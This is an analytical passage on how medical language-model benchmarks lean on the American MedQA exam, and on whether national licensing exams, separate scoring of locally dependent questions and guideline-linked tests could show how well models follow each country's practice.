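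The two Japanese rubrics could also be used to measure how often models give foreign advice to Japanese patients when no list of options suggests it, though their makers didn't do this. A response has followed foreign practice if it meets a criterion in its foreign form but fails the Japanese version. No response did so in the chest-pain case, since none gave a Brazilian number. Counting such responses in the conversations written with the United States in mind would show how often models give American advice.

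## Whether national exams correct the reliance on the American exam

National exam sets can correct the field's reliance on the American exam only if the people who build and compare models use them, and few seem to.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveys 56 medical tests for language models from 2018 to July 2025. English appears in 45 and Chinese in 17, while other languages, such as Japanese, Arabic and Hindi, appear in two to six each. The survey includes MedQA and exam sets from China, India and Spain, but none from Japan, Korea or Poland. Chen and colleagues favoured tests that were often cited or accepted at leading conferences, so the survey is a better guide to which tests researchers pay attention to than to which tests exist.

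They also propose a checklist of 46 questions for judging a medical test. The questions cover contamination, expert involvement and international coding standards, among other things, but none covers which country's practice the answers follow. A test built entirely on American guidelines could get full marks even if its developers didn't disclose that.

### What developers and leaderboards report

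*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) compares four medical leaderboards, which rank models on a shared set of tests, and tabulates five evaluations, including those of GPT-4, Med-PaLM 2 and Claude 3. Three of the leaderboards and all five evaluations use both MedQA and India's MedMCQA. One foreign exam is therefore already a standard test, but its questions are in English, and scores on it are usually treated as another measure of medical knowledge in general.

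Newer test suites include a few more countries. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests, including MedQA, MedMCQA, two sets from Spanish exams and one based on British public health guidance. The suite has no Japanese, Korean or Polish exam set, and it uses the Spanish questions only in English. It combines each model's results into a single win rate.

The win rate hides large differences between the exams. The models averaged 82.5% on CareQA, one of the Spanish sets, 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA. All three were in English, so a language difference can't explain the 17-point spread. The average on the British set was even higher, at 83.1%, so questions about one country's health advice aren't necessarily hard. A hospital in Madrid also couldn't use the win rate to find out how well a model works in Spanish.

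*TELLME* (2026), which proposes a training method, likewise uses Spain's HEAD-QA and India's MedMCQA as general tests of medicine. Developers who build a model for one country are more likely to treat that country's exam as a local test. For instance, the developers of the Korean-trained Llama-3-Motif-102B reported its score on the Korean doctors' exam.

Exam questions are also used to train models. Warner and colleagues offer MedQA's 10,178 training questions and MedMCQA's 182,822 for reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards answers that match the key and training makes those answers more likely. In a trial run, they trained a small Qwen model on MedMCQA's Indian questions, medical calculations and case reports.

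Where the correct answer differs between countries, this kind of training would reward the American answer on MedQA and the Indian answer on MedMCQA, usually on questions that don't name the country. It could therefore strengthen the tendency that national exams are supposed to detect. The effect may be small, because probably few of the questions depend on the country. Warner and colleagues measured only whether the trained model became more accurate.

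### A perfect score on MedQA

MedQA can no longer separate the strongest models. According to *AgentClinic* (2024), the best score rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, compared with a human pass mark of 60% and an expert's score of 87%. In September 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that a model called Darwin had scored 100%.

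No later model can improve on Darwin's perfect score on MedQA. The score also means that Darwin matched the answer key on any question whose answer is now out of date. MedQA dates from 2020, and American guidelines have changed since then, for example on when to treat mildly raised blood pressure.

OpenEvidence, the company behind Darwin, had already announced a score of 100% on the USMLE in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. Darwin's was the first perfect score on MedQA, so the earlier result must have come from a different set of questions. A score of 100% on the American exam can evidently refer to more than one test.

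An American exam is a sensible choice for OpenEvidence. More than a million clinicians in the United States use its product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Darwin is open only to partner institutions and researchers for now, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. The reliance on MedQA becomes a problem when a hospital in Seoul or Kraków has to choose a model and finds only American scores.

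### What the national exams add

For the hospital in Seoul, a Korean exam has several advantages over MedQA. Korean examiners wrote the questions in the language the hospital's doctors use and based the answer key on Korean practice. The exam also covers Korean health law and public health.

A national exam also comes with results for real candidates, which help to explain a model's score. Kweon and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 86.0% on the Korean doctors' exam and 78.7% on the dentists' exam, while candidates averaged 79.7% and 78.2%. The dentists' exam is therefore not much harder for candidates, and GPT-4o's larger drop probably reflects the weakness in dentistry that it also showed on the Polish exams. MedQA has no such figures, because its questions come from several websites and no group of candidates sat them as one exam.

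How well a model appears to do against humans depends on which candidates it is compared with. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Spanish Medical Intern Resident (MIR) Examination* (2025) compared 22 models with the top candidate in the 2025 exam. A model could score lower than that person and still score far above the average candidate.

Examiners also write new questions every year, so a test set that adds them, as Kweon and colleagues plan to do, should always have some that are newer than the models. This only helps with contamination, though. Lasik and colleagues tested 21 models on an enlarged collection of Polish exams and found little sign that the models had memorised the questions, but still concluded that ordinary multiple-choice scores are an unreliable measure of medical competence.

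### What they leave out

Most questions on a national exam would have the same answer in any country and test the same medicine as MedQA. On Peru's exam, for example, only 13 of 180 questions needed local knowledge. The strongest models now score close to the maximum on both MedQA and several national exams, so replacing MedQA with one of those exams does little to distinguish between them.

The answer keys also go out of date. Of the 56 tests that Chen and colleagues surveyed, 45 had no clear maintenance plan. Adding a new exam each year keeps a set current on average but does not update the old keys. Local questions are the most affected, because a new law or guideline can change their answers while the answers to anatomy questions stay correct.

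National exams can't correct the reliance on the American exam for countries that don't publish their exams or lack researchers to turn them into a test. Existing sets come disproportionately from wealthy countries such as Japan, Korea and Spain, although China, India and Vietnam have them too. The survey also includes AfriMed-QA, a set of medical questions from across Africa, but a health ministry in a poor country will usually find no test based on its own licensing exam. Adding all the existing sets would test models against the standards of perhaps a dozen countries instead of one.

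Even a current exam from the right country measures only whether a model gives the answers its examiners expect. Antibiotic resistance can vary between hospitals, and a rural clinic may not have the scanner needed for the test that the answer key recommends. Local doctors may also dispute the key, as with the Swiss question about the toddler's seizure, so a model that gets such a question wrong hasn't necessarily misunderstood local practice.

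A more basic objection applies to every medical exam. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) argues that researchers adopted exams such as the USMLE because they tend to think of models as if they were people. It proposes that each test come with a statement of what its scores are supposed to show, and that hospitals check those claims against their own data. A Polish exam needs this check as much as an American one. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the researcher Deborah Raji recommends asking clinicians how they work and collecting the questions people put to a model in pilot use. These questions would reflect local practice without depending on an exam board, but someone would still have to decide which answers are right.

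### Knowing a guideline and using it

A model can know a country's guidelines well and make little use of them when it sees a patient's results. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, published a test that separates the two. Physicians in China wrote its 1,536 items, mostly from Chinese guidelines, and ten models answered them in Chinese:

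| Type of item | What the model receives | Items | Scores of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question that names the guideline | 319 | 97.5–99.7% |
| Standardized scenario | A stated clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 852 | 29.2–65.8% |
| Real-world scenario | A patient's full laboratory report, with the problem left unstated | 365 | 18.2–44.7% |

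In both kinds of scenario, a model earns points for each criterion its response meets, but loses its points for that item if it makes a serious safety error. In one real-world scenario about a patient with fatty liver disease, the model has to recognise from the blood results that liver scarring is a concern, calculate a risk score, apply the guideline's threshold and suggest next steps.

The models earned an average of 77% of the points for finding the relevant results in these reports, but only 16% for recommending what to do. This weakness didn't show in the multiple-choice scores, where ten models were all nearly perfect and within seven questions of one another.

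Some of the drop comes from the marking. A response earned the points for matching evidence to the case only if it stated the rule and named its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Models averaged 17% on this step but 37% on applying the evidence, so they must often have used a rule without citing it. A response based on an equivalent international guideline may have earned nothing. Longer responses also scored higher, by about six points per 1,000 characters in the two models that Zhao and colleagues checked. No doctors took the test, so we can't tell whether 45% is poor by human standards, as we could with a national exam.

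Local knowledge doesn't seem to decide everything, either. OpenEvidence, a tool built for American clinicians, came first on the Chinese laboratory reports with 44.7%, and Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, came second with 37.4%. Reading a laboratory report is presumably much the same in China and the United States. On the standardized scenarios, Baichuan-M4 came first and OpenEvidence seventh. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Zhao and colleagues ran OpenEvidence through its website and most of the other models through programming interfaces.

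### How local questions disappear in the total

Even the local questions that an exam does contain have little effect on its total score. Suppose 10 of an exam's 200 questions, or 5%, have a different right answer in the United States. A model that always answers as an American doctor would loses at most five points, and it can still lead the table. With invented figures:

| | 190 questions with the same answer in both countries | 10 questions with different answers | Total |
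|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, always American | 186 | 0 | 186 (93.0%) |
| Model B, knows local practice | 174 | 9 | 183 (91.5%) |

The total is a weighted average:

total = (1 − d) × accuracy on shared questions + d × accuracy on differing questions

Here d is the share of questions whose answers differ. If d is 5%, model A can get all of those questions wrong while model B gets them all right, and A will still score higher overall if it leads by more than 5.3 points (0.05 ÷ 0.95) on the other questions. Differences of that size between models are common.

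A larger share of local questions would make little difference. A model that missed all 25 questions on law, certification and public health in Poland's LEK but answered the rest correctly would still score 87.5%, far above the pass mark.

Averaging the exam with other tests in a suite dilutes the local questions a second time. If the exam is one of 30 tests in a simple average, the five points that model A loses lower its overall score by less than 0.2 points. Adding exams from more countries doesn't solve the problem, because a large majority of the questions on each one are shared. Even if every model gives the wrong local answer, the ranking may hardly change, as happened when physicians adapted HealthBench for Japan.

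### Reporting local questions separately

The simplest remedy is to publish separate scores for the shared questions and the others. Model A would get 98% on the shared questions and 0% on the others, while model B would get 92% and 90%. A hospital could then choose B, or choose A and give it the local guidelines.

Someone would first have to label the questions, and a plain "local" label isn't enough. Some local questions have an American answer that a model could give by habit, while others concern institutions that exist in only one country. Examples from earlier sections show the difference:

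| Subject of the question | Local answer | American answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain on urination after unprotected sex | Chlamydia | Chlamydia | Shared |
| Usual dose of alteplase for a stroke in Japan | 0.6 mg per kg | 0.9 mg per kg | Different |
| Whom a Korean hospital can ask to cover a runaway patient's bill | Head of the Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service | None | Local only |

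Errors on the "different" questions can show that a model tends to follow American practice, but errors on the "local only" questions show only which facts about the country it lacks.

The labels should come from doctors who know both countries' practice, or from one doctor from each country. They should label the questions before seeing any model's answers. If they looked only at questions that models got wrong, they would miss the local questions that models got right, and the local score would be too low. Two people should also label each question independently, since a difference in emphasis between two guidelines may or may not change the right answer.

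Each label also needs a source and a date. For their Chinese test, Zhao and colleagues already link every medical claim in the marking criteria to a passage in a guideline or textbook, and record the document's version, the region it covers and the patients it applies to. When a guideline changes, they can look up which criteria depend on it, though they haven't yet tried this on a real revision. An exam set would need one such record for the local answer and another for the American answer.

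This would be a lot of work for a set with thousands of questions. A language model could first flag the questions that seem to depend on the country, but it would tend to miss those that depend on local rules it hasn't learned, which matter most. So doctors should also read a random sample of the unflagged questions. If they found two local questions in a sample of 100, a set with 4,000 unflagged questions would probably contain about 80.

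A single exam also has too few local questions for a reliable score. If 5% of questions are local, an exam of 200 has only ten, and a model that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run could easily get anywhere from six to ten of them right. With 100 local questions, chance would usually move its score by no more than about eight points, but a researcher would need ten such exams to find that many. The doctors' part of KorMedMCQA has 2,489 questions and at that rate might contain about 124 local ones, but its questions go back to 2012, so doctors would have to check many of the answer keys against current rules.

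Writing new questions about local rules may be less work than searching old exams for them. Epstein's test of Australian rules uses new questions, so its score leaves out medicine that is the same everywhere. However, it lacks the human candidates' results that the exams have, and its answer key can go out of date, as theirs can.
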